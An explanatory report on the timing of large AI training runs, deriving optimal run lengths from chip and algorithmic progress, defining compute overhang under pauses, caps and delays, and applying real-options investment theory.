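# When to start large AI training runs, and whether pauses store up sudden jumps in capability

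## The decision to start a training run, and the meaning of compute overhang

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model, from the first step of training to the finished weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The largest runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chips deliver more performance per dollar each year and training methods improve, so a run that starts next year will get more out of the same budget than one that starts today. But starting today leaves more time before any given deadline and yields a product sooner.

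Improvements in chips and methods also complicate any attempt to slow AI development. If governments or companies halt or limit large training runs, chips and methods may keep improving while nobody uses them at full scale. This unused potential is usually called "compute overhang", where "compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. These improvements raise the questions of when a developer gains by waiting, and whether developers take up the unused gains in one sudden jump when a restriction ends or progress resumes at about its old pace.

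Both are live questions in December 2026 because OpenAI reportedly paused frontier training efforts in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and Anthropic has reportedly put off its next model's first training stage from November to at least January (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed common limits on training, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

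### What a training run consists of

Training an AI model takes chips, electricity and data. *AI scaling*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes a consistent rise in AI performance to growth in these inputs. Computing capacity is commonly measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

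Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The compute C of a run is

C = n × p × u × L

where n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, u the fraction of that peak which the run achieves, and L its length in seconds. To take round numbers, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, working at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips would need 200 days.

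The run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers follow its progress through the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln q over a sample of text that the model did not train on, where q is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 (ln 2) corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results.

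After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as science problems or programming exercises, and training reinforces whatever led to a good result. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from, whereas a model working on a machine-checkable task may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit of information, whether the answer was right. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* concludes that reinforcement learning teaches a model much less per hour of chip time than pretraining does. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. A developer that delays its next pretraining run can therefore keep improving its existing model, and the loss will not reflect the improvement.

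Some choices are hard to revise once pretraining has begun. The network's size and internal layout generally stay the same, as does the scheme that cuts text into tokens, because weights learned for one design are of little use in another. Starting again means losing the chip time already used. Developers can still change much else. They save copies of the weights at intervals, so they can stop a run and resume it, return to an earlier state, or train for longer than planned. Meta's engineers changed both the data mixture and the number of tokens per training step while pretraining Llama 3, according to their 2024 technical report. Most decisions about reinforcement learning can wait until pretraining is nearly over.

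A developer may have to finish a training run on its original chips, or it may be able to swap in newer ones partway. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, the main attempt to model the timing decision, treats these two cases separately and gets quite different answers. In either case, the run competes with other uses of the same hardware. In an illustrative breakdown in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a developer uses 64% of its compute for research into new capabilities and 19% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle.

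### Price-performance and growth rates

Price-performance is the amount of calculation per second that a dollar of chips buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it in FLOP per second per dollar, adjusted for inflation. It rises when chips improve or when the same chips get cheaper. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, a dollar spent on H100-class chips in early 2023 bought about four-fifths as much performance as it would at the H100's 2025 price.

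Models of timing usually assume that price-performance H grows smoothly:

H(t) = H₀ e^(gt)

Here t is time in years, H₀ is the starting level and g is the continuous growth rate. Published estimates more often give a yearly multiple m, which must be converted to g. One year of growth multiplies H by e^g, so m = e^g and g = ln m. For a multiple of 1.35x a year, g = ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 2.3 years. Using 0.35 for g is an easy mistake, and it would imply growth of 1.42x a year. The error gets larger as growth gets faster. If H triples every year, g is about 1.10, but the same mistake would give 2.

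A rate of 1.35x is within the range of older estimates, which vary with the chips sampled. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that price-performance grew more slowly for the top chips of each period than for chips typically used in machine-learning research. The newest figure is slightly different because it measures the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023.

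| Estimate | Yearly multiple | Continuous rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top GPUs (Epoch AI) | 1.26x | 0.23 | 2.95 years |
| Rate used in *The Longest Training Run* | 1.32x | 0.281 | 2.5 years |
| Worked example | 1.35x | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| GPUs typical of research (Epoch AI) | 1.40x | 0.33 | 2.07 years |
| Average AI chip spending since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49x | 0.40 | 1.7 years |

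Actual price-performance improves less smoothly than the curve. Epoch AI found it nearly flat through mid-2024, after which it roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation grew to a majority of new spending. Waiting a few months in 2023 therefore gained a developer almost nothing, but waiting through the change to Blackwell gained more than two years' worth of growth at 1.35x a year. The curve is more reliable for a wait of several years than for one of six weeks.

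Once we know how fast price-performance grows, we can calculate when to start a training run. Epoch AI imagines a researcher who has to finish by a deadline and wants the most compute per dollar by then. Suppose the researcher buys all the chips on the first day of the run and price-performance grows by 1.35x a year. If the deadline is ten years off, waiting one year shortens the training time by a tenth, but each dollar buys chips that are 35% more powerful, so the run gets about 22% more compute (1.35 × 0.9 ≈ 1.22). If the deadline is two years off, the same wait halves the training time, and the run gets about a third less compute.

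### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago takes 10²⁵ now. The name is a little misleading, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms.

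Newer data may even contribute more to efficiency than newer model recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on various combinations of public recipes and public text datasets, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, newer data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. The runs were millions of times smaller than those at the frontier, so the split could well be different at full scale.

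Effective compute combines hardware and methods in one number. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year t₀:

C_eff = C × e^(a(t − t₀))

where a is the continuous rate of algorithmic progress. One advantage of continuous rates shows here, since multiples multiply but rates simply add. On a constant budget and for a run of constant length, price-performance growing at 1.35x a year and algorithms improving at an assumed 3x a year give 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, or growth in effective compute of about 4x a year.

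Many algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scale, but the formula uses a single multiplier for runs of every size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect of scale with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. It might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. An estimate of effective compute therefore holds only for runs of a certain size, and a developer confined to small runs may not know how much its newest methods would save in a large one.

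### Three meanings of overhang

The word "overhang" had a somewhat different meaning when it entered discussions of AI. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) considers a future in which chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, plenty of computing power to run them already exists, which the paper calls a "computing overhang". Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in much the same sense in *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, the overhang forms because the algorithms are missing, not because anybody is holding back. Policy could release or prevent it only by acting on the supply of chips or on research.

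In the debate about pauses, and in the rest of this report, overhang means the gap between the effective compute that developers could put into a training run and what they actually use. The methods are known, and the chips or the money to buy them are available, but a rule or a voluntary decision stops developers from using them in large runs. The gap is a ratio, often given in orders of magnitude. An overhang of one order of magnitude means that developers could train with ten times the effective compute they are using.

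"Overhang" can also mean that the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Muehlhauser and Salamon had this possibility in mind, as did Bostrom. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token and running the model takes about two, so at the same efficiency a cluster can generate text roughly three times as fast as it processed the training data. If it processed 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, it could produce about 5 million tokens per second, enough for about 100,000 copies each generating 50 tokens per second. Real systems generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true number would be lower.

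These copies could appear within days of the end of training, whereas an overhang in training compute takes effect only after a new run of weeks or months. The two effects can also add up, because chips that accumulate during a restriction can afterwards be used both to train a larger model and to run it. However, there may be little spare capacity for new copies. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity, but *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. While that lasts, most new copies would have to take capacity from paying customers.

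### Pauses, caps and delays

A pause halts the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A cap limits a particular quantity and leaves developers free to do what they like within that limit. The quantity may be the compute of a single run, the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's proposal, or pretraining loss, as in the version of Pachocki's idea that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A delay moves the start of one run, or one use of a model, to a later date without limiting its size.

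Everyday usage is looser. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses "paused" for Anthropic's postponement, which is a delay in the terms above. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the postponement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues instead for pacing, the term that has caught on in 2026 for deliberately slowing progress in frontier capabilities without stopping it.

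The distinction affects how much overhang builds up. Suppose that the largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, that budgets and run lengths stay constant, and that price-performance and algorithms keep improving at 1.35x and 3x a year. After a two-year pause, developers could train with 1.35² × 3² ≈ 16 times the effective compute of the last model, an overhang of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Under a two-year cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, the overhang is only a factor of 1.35² ≈ 1.8, because developers keep using better algorithms as they arrive and only the hardware gain goes unused. A six-week delay adds about 18% to the effective compute of the postponed run, which uses that gain as soon as it starts.

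All of these figures hold only if progress in chips and algorithms continues at full speed during the restriction. That is doubtful, especially for algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new ones, and they learn a good deal from large runs.

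## How long a training run should last while chips and algorithms improve

Astronomers worked out the basic rule long before AI developers needed it. The half-joking 1999 paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, shows that when a calculation would take years, a researcher can sometimes finish it sooner by waiting to buy a faster computer.

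### Waiting in order to finish sooner

The paper takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a job would take N months on today's computer. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after a total of

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If the job would take R months on the computers now on sale, waiting one more month shortens it by about gR months, where g is the continuous growth rate of computing power. Waiting therefore makes the job finish earlier as long as gR is greater than 1, or R is greater than 1/g. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 1/g is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. The researcher should wait until the job would take 26 months, and then start. A job that already takes less than that will finish earliest if it starts immediately.

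The best waiting time is (1/g) × ln(gN), where g is the growth rate of computing speed and N is how long the job would take if started today. For a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is one year, and Gottbrath and colleagues calculate that the researcher then finishes 3.25 months earlier than by starting immediately. Longer jobs gain far more from waiting. For a job that would take 100 months today, the best wait is 35 months, which brings the total time, including the wait, down to 61 months.

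The advice depends on growth continuing throughout the wait. *Simulations* (2012), a physics text that contains the same calculation under the heading "When not to compute", warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A researcher who waits three years for a faster machine and does not get one has lost that time.

### The most compute by a deadline

AI developers seldom have a fixed amount of computation to complete, because more compute generally makes a better model. Epoch AI's 2022 model in *The Longest Training Run* therefore fixes the finishing date T instead, and solves for the starting date S that gives the most compute per dollar by then.

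The researcher spends the whole budget on chips at time S. Each dollar buys H(S) = H₀e^(gS) FLOP per second, and the chips run until T, so the compute per dollar is

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S).

Differentiating with respect to S gives

dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1].

The derivative is positive while more than 1/g years remain, so waiting increases the total until that point and reduces it afterward. The best run length, L = T − S, is therefore 1/g.

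Comparing percentages gives the same result. Starting a day later improves the chips by a fraction g/365 but shortens a run of 365 × L days by a fraction 1/(365 × L). The two are equal when L = 1/g. This is the astronomers' rule again, because in both problems the researcher weighs a proportional gain in speed against a proportional loss of time. The best run length doesn't depend on the size of the budget, the starting level H₀ or the deadline.

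With Epoch AI's rate of 0.281 for chips, the best length for a training run is about 3.55 years. In Epoch AI's example, with a budget of $1 billion and a deadline of 2030, the best time to start is mid-2026. Chips from that date, running at peak speed, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the deadline. A run that started in 2022 would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP because it would spend eight years on old hardware, and one that started in 2029 would reach 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

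These totals also show that the exact length matters little unless it is far from the best length, 1/g. A run that lasts x times the best length gets x × e^(1−x) of the maximum compute. A run of half the best length still gets 82%, and one of double the best length gets 74%, but one of four times the best length gets only 20%.

Developers can have good reasons to train for less than 1/g, such as wanting an earlier release. In this model, they have no reason to train for longer, because starting later would give them more compute by the same date. Epoch AI therefore treats 1/g as an upper limit on run length, not a forecast of how long developers will train.

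### Better algorithms and growing budgets

Chips are not the only thing that improves during a wait. Suppose that developers settle on their training methods at the start of the run and keep them until the end. A run that starts later then benefits from better methods throughout, and each FLOP is worth e^(aS), where a is the rate of algorithmic progress. The quantity to maximise becomes

e^((g + a)S) × (T − S),

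and the best length becomes 1/(g + a). Any other source of exponential growth that the developer locks in at the start enters in the same way, by adding its rate to the denominator.

For algorithms, Epoch AI used a measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. That gives a = ln 44 / 7 ≈ 0.541, which lowers the limit from 3.55 years to 1.22 years. Epoch AI called this rate the biggest uncertainty in its model. The measurement came from computer vision and predated most of the research on how to scale language models.

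Budgets had been growing faster. The compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 per year. Subtracting 0.281 for better chips leaves 1.03 for higher spending, or growth of about 2.8x a year. If a developer must spend all its money on the first day, waiting gives it more to spend, and the limit on run length from better chips and growing budgets is 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months. Including algorithmic progress raises the combined rate to 1.85 and shortens the limit to 6.5 months.

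The rate of budget growth needs more care than the other two rates, because a developer's future budget may depend on revenue from the model it is about to train. Nvidia's next chip will arrive whether or not the developer waits for it, but a company that expects its spending to grow by 2.8x a year can't assume that growth will continue if it releases nothing.

### Adding chips during the run

A developer also doesn't need to spend all its money on the first day. It can interrupt the run, connect more chips and carry on. With a budget I(t) that grows at rate b, the compute available by the deadline has two parts:

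F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du,

where the integral runs from S to T. The chips that the developer buys at the start provide the first part. The integral adds up the contribution of chips bought later, as new money I′(u) arrives, each batch working from its purchase until the deadline.

Differentiating the first part gives H(S)I(S) × [(g + b)L − 1]. Differentiating the integral gives −H(S)I(S) × bL, because a later start leaves fewer purchases to make during the run. The terms in b cancel in the sum, which is zero when gL = 1, so the best length is again 1/g, or 3.55 years.

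The cancellation occurs because money that arrives next March buys the chips available in March, whether the run starts in January or March. Postponing the start brings in no extra money and can only change how the developer uses the money it already has. The developer therefore has no reason to wait for a larger budget, but still has a reason to wait for better chips.

In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the developer can add chips but must keep the algorithms it started with. The condition for the best length is now

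(1 + a/(b + g)) × gL + ab/(b + g)² × (e^((b + g)L) − 1) = 1,

which has no neat algebraic solution. With Epoch AI's original rates, the numerical solution is 10.2 months.

Growing budgets matter again in this case, reducing the limit below the 1.22 years found with chips and algorithms alone, even though the developer can spend new money at any time. When budgets grow quickly, chips added late in the run do much of the computation, but they must use the methods the developer chose at the start. Starting later gives those chips better methods and loses only time on the small initial cluster.

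| What grows while the developer waits | Chips added mid-run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | No | 3.55 years |
| Chip price-performance and budget | Yes | 3.55 years |
| Chip price-performance and algorithms | No | 1.22 years |
| Chip price-performance, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chip price-performance and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chip price-performance, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |

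In practice, a network designed for older chips may use newly added ones poorly, because chip generations differ in memory, connection speed and the number formats they handle efficiently. Large runs also break down. When Meta trained its OPT model, hardware failures prevented the engineers from running the cluster for more than a day or two at a time. Both problems favour shorter runs than the formulas give.

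### Faster growth since 2022

In 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the limit with algorithms improving at 3x a year and price-performance at 1.35x. The sum takes one line:

L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The 90% confidence interval for the limit on training length runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2x to 6x a year. Chip improvements now affect the limit much less than algorithmic progress does. The latest estimate of price-performance growth, 1.49x a year, would shorten the limit only to 8.0 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 6x a year, which would shorten the limit to 1/(ln 6 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.478 years, or about 5.7 months.

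Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the 2025 figure, reasoning that developers can add new chips during a run. The case from May 2026 suggests that this is only partly right. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms, and budgets still growing at the 2022 rate of 1.03, the longer condition above gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6. The difference is well within the published interval, but it means 8.6 months is probably too high if developers keep the same algorithms for the whole run.

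Developers may not have to keep every choice they made at the start of a run. They can change the data mixture halfway through, and in Patel and Han's small experiments newer data brought larger gains than newer model recipes. If a developer could adopt every improvement on the day it appeared, the limit would be ln(1 + a/g)/a, or about 17 months at the 2025 rates. If a developer could adopt half of the progress (measured as a continuous rate) mid-run and the other half only at the start, the limit would be about 11 months. The limit therefore depends as much on how much of the training recipe a developer can replace mid-run as on the speed of progress.

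OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows that a long run can benefit from new ideas along the way, but that starting over with those ideas can take much less training. OpenAI's engineers revised the network and training settings throughout the original run, then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. OpenAI reported that Rerun needed only 20% as much training to win 98% of its games against the finished original. The team could not have begun with Rerun, however, because it developed the final design during the first run.

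### Current run lengths

Epoch AI lists the training times of notable models since 2010. Training times for the largest language models grew quickly until 2023 and have changed little since.

| Model | Publication | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
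| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG AI Research) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute rose about 68-fold and training time about sixfold. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, compute rose another 17-fold while training time fell slightly, so the increase came from more and better chips. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 took longer to train than Grok 3, though each used about a hundredth of its compute.

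A 90-day run lasts about a third of the 8.6-month limit. By the formula x × e^(1−x), it gets about 66% of the effective compute that the same money could have bought by the same date. At a combined growth rate of 1.40 a year, the shortfall equals about three and a half months of progress. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same run would get 84%.

Training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's fit to 38 models. If that trend continues, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This estimate starts from the fitted line, which was already above the actual length of the latest large runs. If training times instead grew by 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would not reach 8.6 months until about April 2028. The length of large runs has been flat since GPT-4,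 which gives some reason to doubt even that date.

Developers have mostly disclosed the chips or compute used to train their 2026 models, rather than the training time. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to a company briefing reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has written that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasts 29 days on 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, or 145 days on 20,000 of them. Both are shorter than the 5.7 months that sixfold algorithmic progress would allow.

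### Whether developers reason this way

In spring 2023, participants in a mentorship programme that paired Epoch AI researchers with Harvard students tested the model on past training runs. The data covered 746 runs, but most lacked a training time, and only 95 had enough information to use. The longest lasted 180 days, which exceeded only the strictest limit at the time, 5.4 months. That limit accounted for growth in chips, algorithms and budgets, and assumed faster algorithmic progress than the original 2022 model did.

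The data fit the proposed limits on run length better than the explanation of how developers choose that length. If developers were trading training time against chip quality, they should have been using recent chips. Their chips were 2.54 years old on average, which meant giving up about half the available price-performance. Among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. Longer runs should also have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, since their developers had bought earlier. The data showed no such pattern in any year except 2016, which had only four runs.

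Compute per dollar rose steeply with training time. Among runs of more than 100 hours, length accounted for 85% of the variation. Some of this correlation is automatic, because compute per dollar is price-performance multiplied by length. But it also indicates that most developers could have got more from their chips by training for longer, as the formula predicts for runs far below 1/g. The correlation is good evidence that developers were not aiming for the optimum, but it doesn't count against the upper limit.

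Members of EleutherAI, a community of open-source AI researchers, confirmed that they did not plan around future chips, in part because hardware improved in jumps that were hard to forecast. The test showed with more than 95% confidence that the model misdescribed past decisions, though the write-up still described the limits as plausible. It also gave its own rough estimate, based on the longest run in the data, that few runs before 2030 would last more than six months.

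Epoch AI's current list contains two training runs longer than 8.6 months. OpenAI Five trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, a system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto that learned to play games, trained for 272. But neither team was trying to buy as much compute as possible by a deadline. DreamerV3's run used 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single chip could perform in the same time.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive and a co-author of the original model, has since replied that the limit can hold even if nobody calculates it. As Sevilla understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. Sevilla still expects a limit of about a year to be roughly binding if chips and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have in recent years.

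The original paper contains a mechanism that would produce this result. Many developers start runs at different times, and in any quarter the most compute-intensive new model will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. Developers who train for much too long fall behind, whatever their reasons.

This selection argument is much stronger for very long runs than for runs near the optimal length. A developer that trains for four times the best length loses 80% of its potential compute, which few could make up with a larger budget. One that trains for half the best length loses only 18%, which it can make up with a budget about a fifth larger. Competition can therefore explain an absence of three-year runs, but not why so many large runs last about 90 days.

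The timing of releases explains that better. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and released it in August 2025. Epoch AI argues that a larger pretraining run of several months, followed by further training, would have taken too much time or too much of the compute OpenAI needed for experiments. OpenAI got a state-of-the-art model sooner by improving the later training stages instead.

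### Rented chips, reused chips and parallel training

The 1/g formula includes the full price of every chip in the cost of a single run, as if the chips had no value afterwards. A developer that rents chips pays only for the hours it uses, so doubling the length of the run doubles both the compute and the bill. Compute per dollar then depends only on the starting date, and a later start is always better. The ideal plan is therefore to wait until just before the deadline, rent an enormous number of chips and train very briefly.

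Much the same applies to a developer that owns its chips and has other work for them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that most research compute goes to other things, such as experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Newly published accounts from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, support this finding. When such a company trains a model, it gives up the other work its chips could have done during those weeks. It can use all its chips for experiments most of the year, then use them all for one short run with the newest methods. Renting chips and reusing them for other work therefore shorten training runs to less than 1/g, which remains the upper limit.

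Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because its steps have to happen in order. Each step adjusts the weights that the next one starts from. More chips can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the adjustment very little. A run that needs a million steps of five seconds each will take 58 days, however many chips it uses.

There may also not be enough chips in one place. The example run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. Finishing it in a week would take 1.4 million chips, nearly all the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre. Epoch AI therefore expects the renting argument to apply to runs that need a small fraction of the available capacity, and did not apply it to the largest ones.

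Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers how far this can go. Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.8x a year since 2020, and would have grown 3.2x a year if every run had lasted equally long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, but these rates imply closer to a quarter (ln(4.8/3.2) / ln 4.8 ≈ 0.26).

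Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep the total computation per run growing at the old pace only by adding computing power faster. The computing power used for frontier runs has been growing by about 2.4x a year, and the world's stock of Nvidia computing power by 2.3x. Frontier runs could grow faster than the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it, leaving less for experiments and paying customers.

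## The value of waiting when progress is uncertain

The 1/g rule assumes that future progress is known, but a new chip may ship six months late, a promising method may fail at scale, and demand for the finished model may be far from the forecast. Epoch AI left this uncertainty out of its formulas but expected it to make training runs shorter, because unsure investors avoid committing capital to long projects. Economists treat the problem more exactly with the theory of real options, which gives a rule for how good an investment must look before a firm should make it now rather than wait.

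### Real options

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, now or later, an investment that is costly to reverse. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, a firm that could build a factory can pay the construction cost and receive something of uncertain value, or it can wait and see what happens.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future income at 10% a year.

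The expected price is $100 in every year, so the income from the factory is worth $1,100 today, and building now for $800 gains $300. But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would then pay $800 for a factory worth $1,650, a gain of $850. That gain is worth $386 today, after discounting it by a year and multiplying by the one-half probability that the price rises. Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

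The firm gains by waiting because it avoids being stuck with a factory worth only $550 if widgets sell for $50. If the factory cost less than $642, or if the probability of a price rise were above 88%, the firm should build at once.

The firm should also build at once if it could get nearly all its money back after bad news. In this example, the resale price must be at least $740 for building now to be as good as waiting, so waiting can be the better choice even when a firm could recover 90% of its cost.

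### The trigger value

Most projects change in value continually. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest in such a project, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* made the result standard. The value V of the completed project follows a random path:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the drift, the average growth rate of the project's value, and σ is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the value's yearly percentage change. dz is a random shock. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive the project, and it discounts the future at a rate ρ. ρ must be higher than α, or the firm would always gain by waiting longer.

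The opportunity never expires, so the best policy is to invest when V first reaches some fixed level V\*. The firm then gains V\* − I, but it may have to wait a long time. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar paid when the value reaches V\* is worth (V/V\*)^β today, on average, so the whole opportunity is worth

(V\* − I) × (V/V\*)^β.

A higher V\* gives a larger gain, but the gain comes later and may never come. The expression is largest when

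V\*/I = β/(β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2ρ/σ²].

The trigger value, V\*/I, is the ratio of a project's value to its cost at which investing now beats waiting. With a drift of 5%, a discount rate of 15% and a volatility of 40%, β is about 1.57 and the trigger value is about 2.8. A firm should not spend $1 billion on such a project until it is worth about $2.8 billion. Under the usual rule, the firm would invest as soon as the project's value exceeded its $1 billion cost.

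Part of this gap comes from growth in the value, and the rest comes from volatility. If the value grows by exactly 5% a year, a short delay saves interest on the cost at a rate of ρI and loses value at a rate of (ρ − α)V. The two are equal when V/I = ρ/(ρ − α) = 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.

| Volatility σ | β | Trigger value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.92 |
| 40% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 60% | 1.34 | 3.92 |

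Uncertainty raises the trigger value because a firm that hasn't invested benefits from good surprises but can ignore bad ones. If the project's value collapses, the firm doesn't invest, so a large fall hurts it no more than a small one. Wider swings therefore increase what it can gain by waiting but not what it can lose. This holds even for a firm that doesn't mind risk. If investors do, higher volatility may also raise the return they demand, which can offset the effect.

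Pindyck uses the theory to explain how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, while spending less on developing their fields.

A firm loses little if it misses the trigger value by a moderate amount. In the example with 40% volatility, a firm whose project is worth twice its cost gains $1.00 per dollar of cost by investing immediately and $1.06 by waiting for the best moment. If the project is worth 1.5 times its cost, the gains are $0.50 and $0.68.

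The trigger value depends heavily on how the project's value changes during the wait. If the value tends to shrink by 39% a year (α = −0.5) and the other figures stay the same, the trigger value falls from 2.8 to 1.15. The opportunity may also disappear altogether, for example if a rival gets there first. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of this kind has the same effect as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + λ, where λ is the yearly rate of such losses. With λ = 0.2, the trigger value in the main example is 1.8.

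### Chips that arrive in generations

New chips improve price-performance in steps. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T years away, and that chips with k times the performance per dollar will go on sale in τ years. Buying now gives T years of computation at today's speed. Waiting gives k(T − τ), which is more if

T > kτ/(k − 1).

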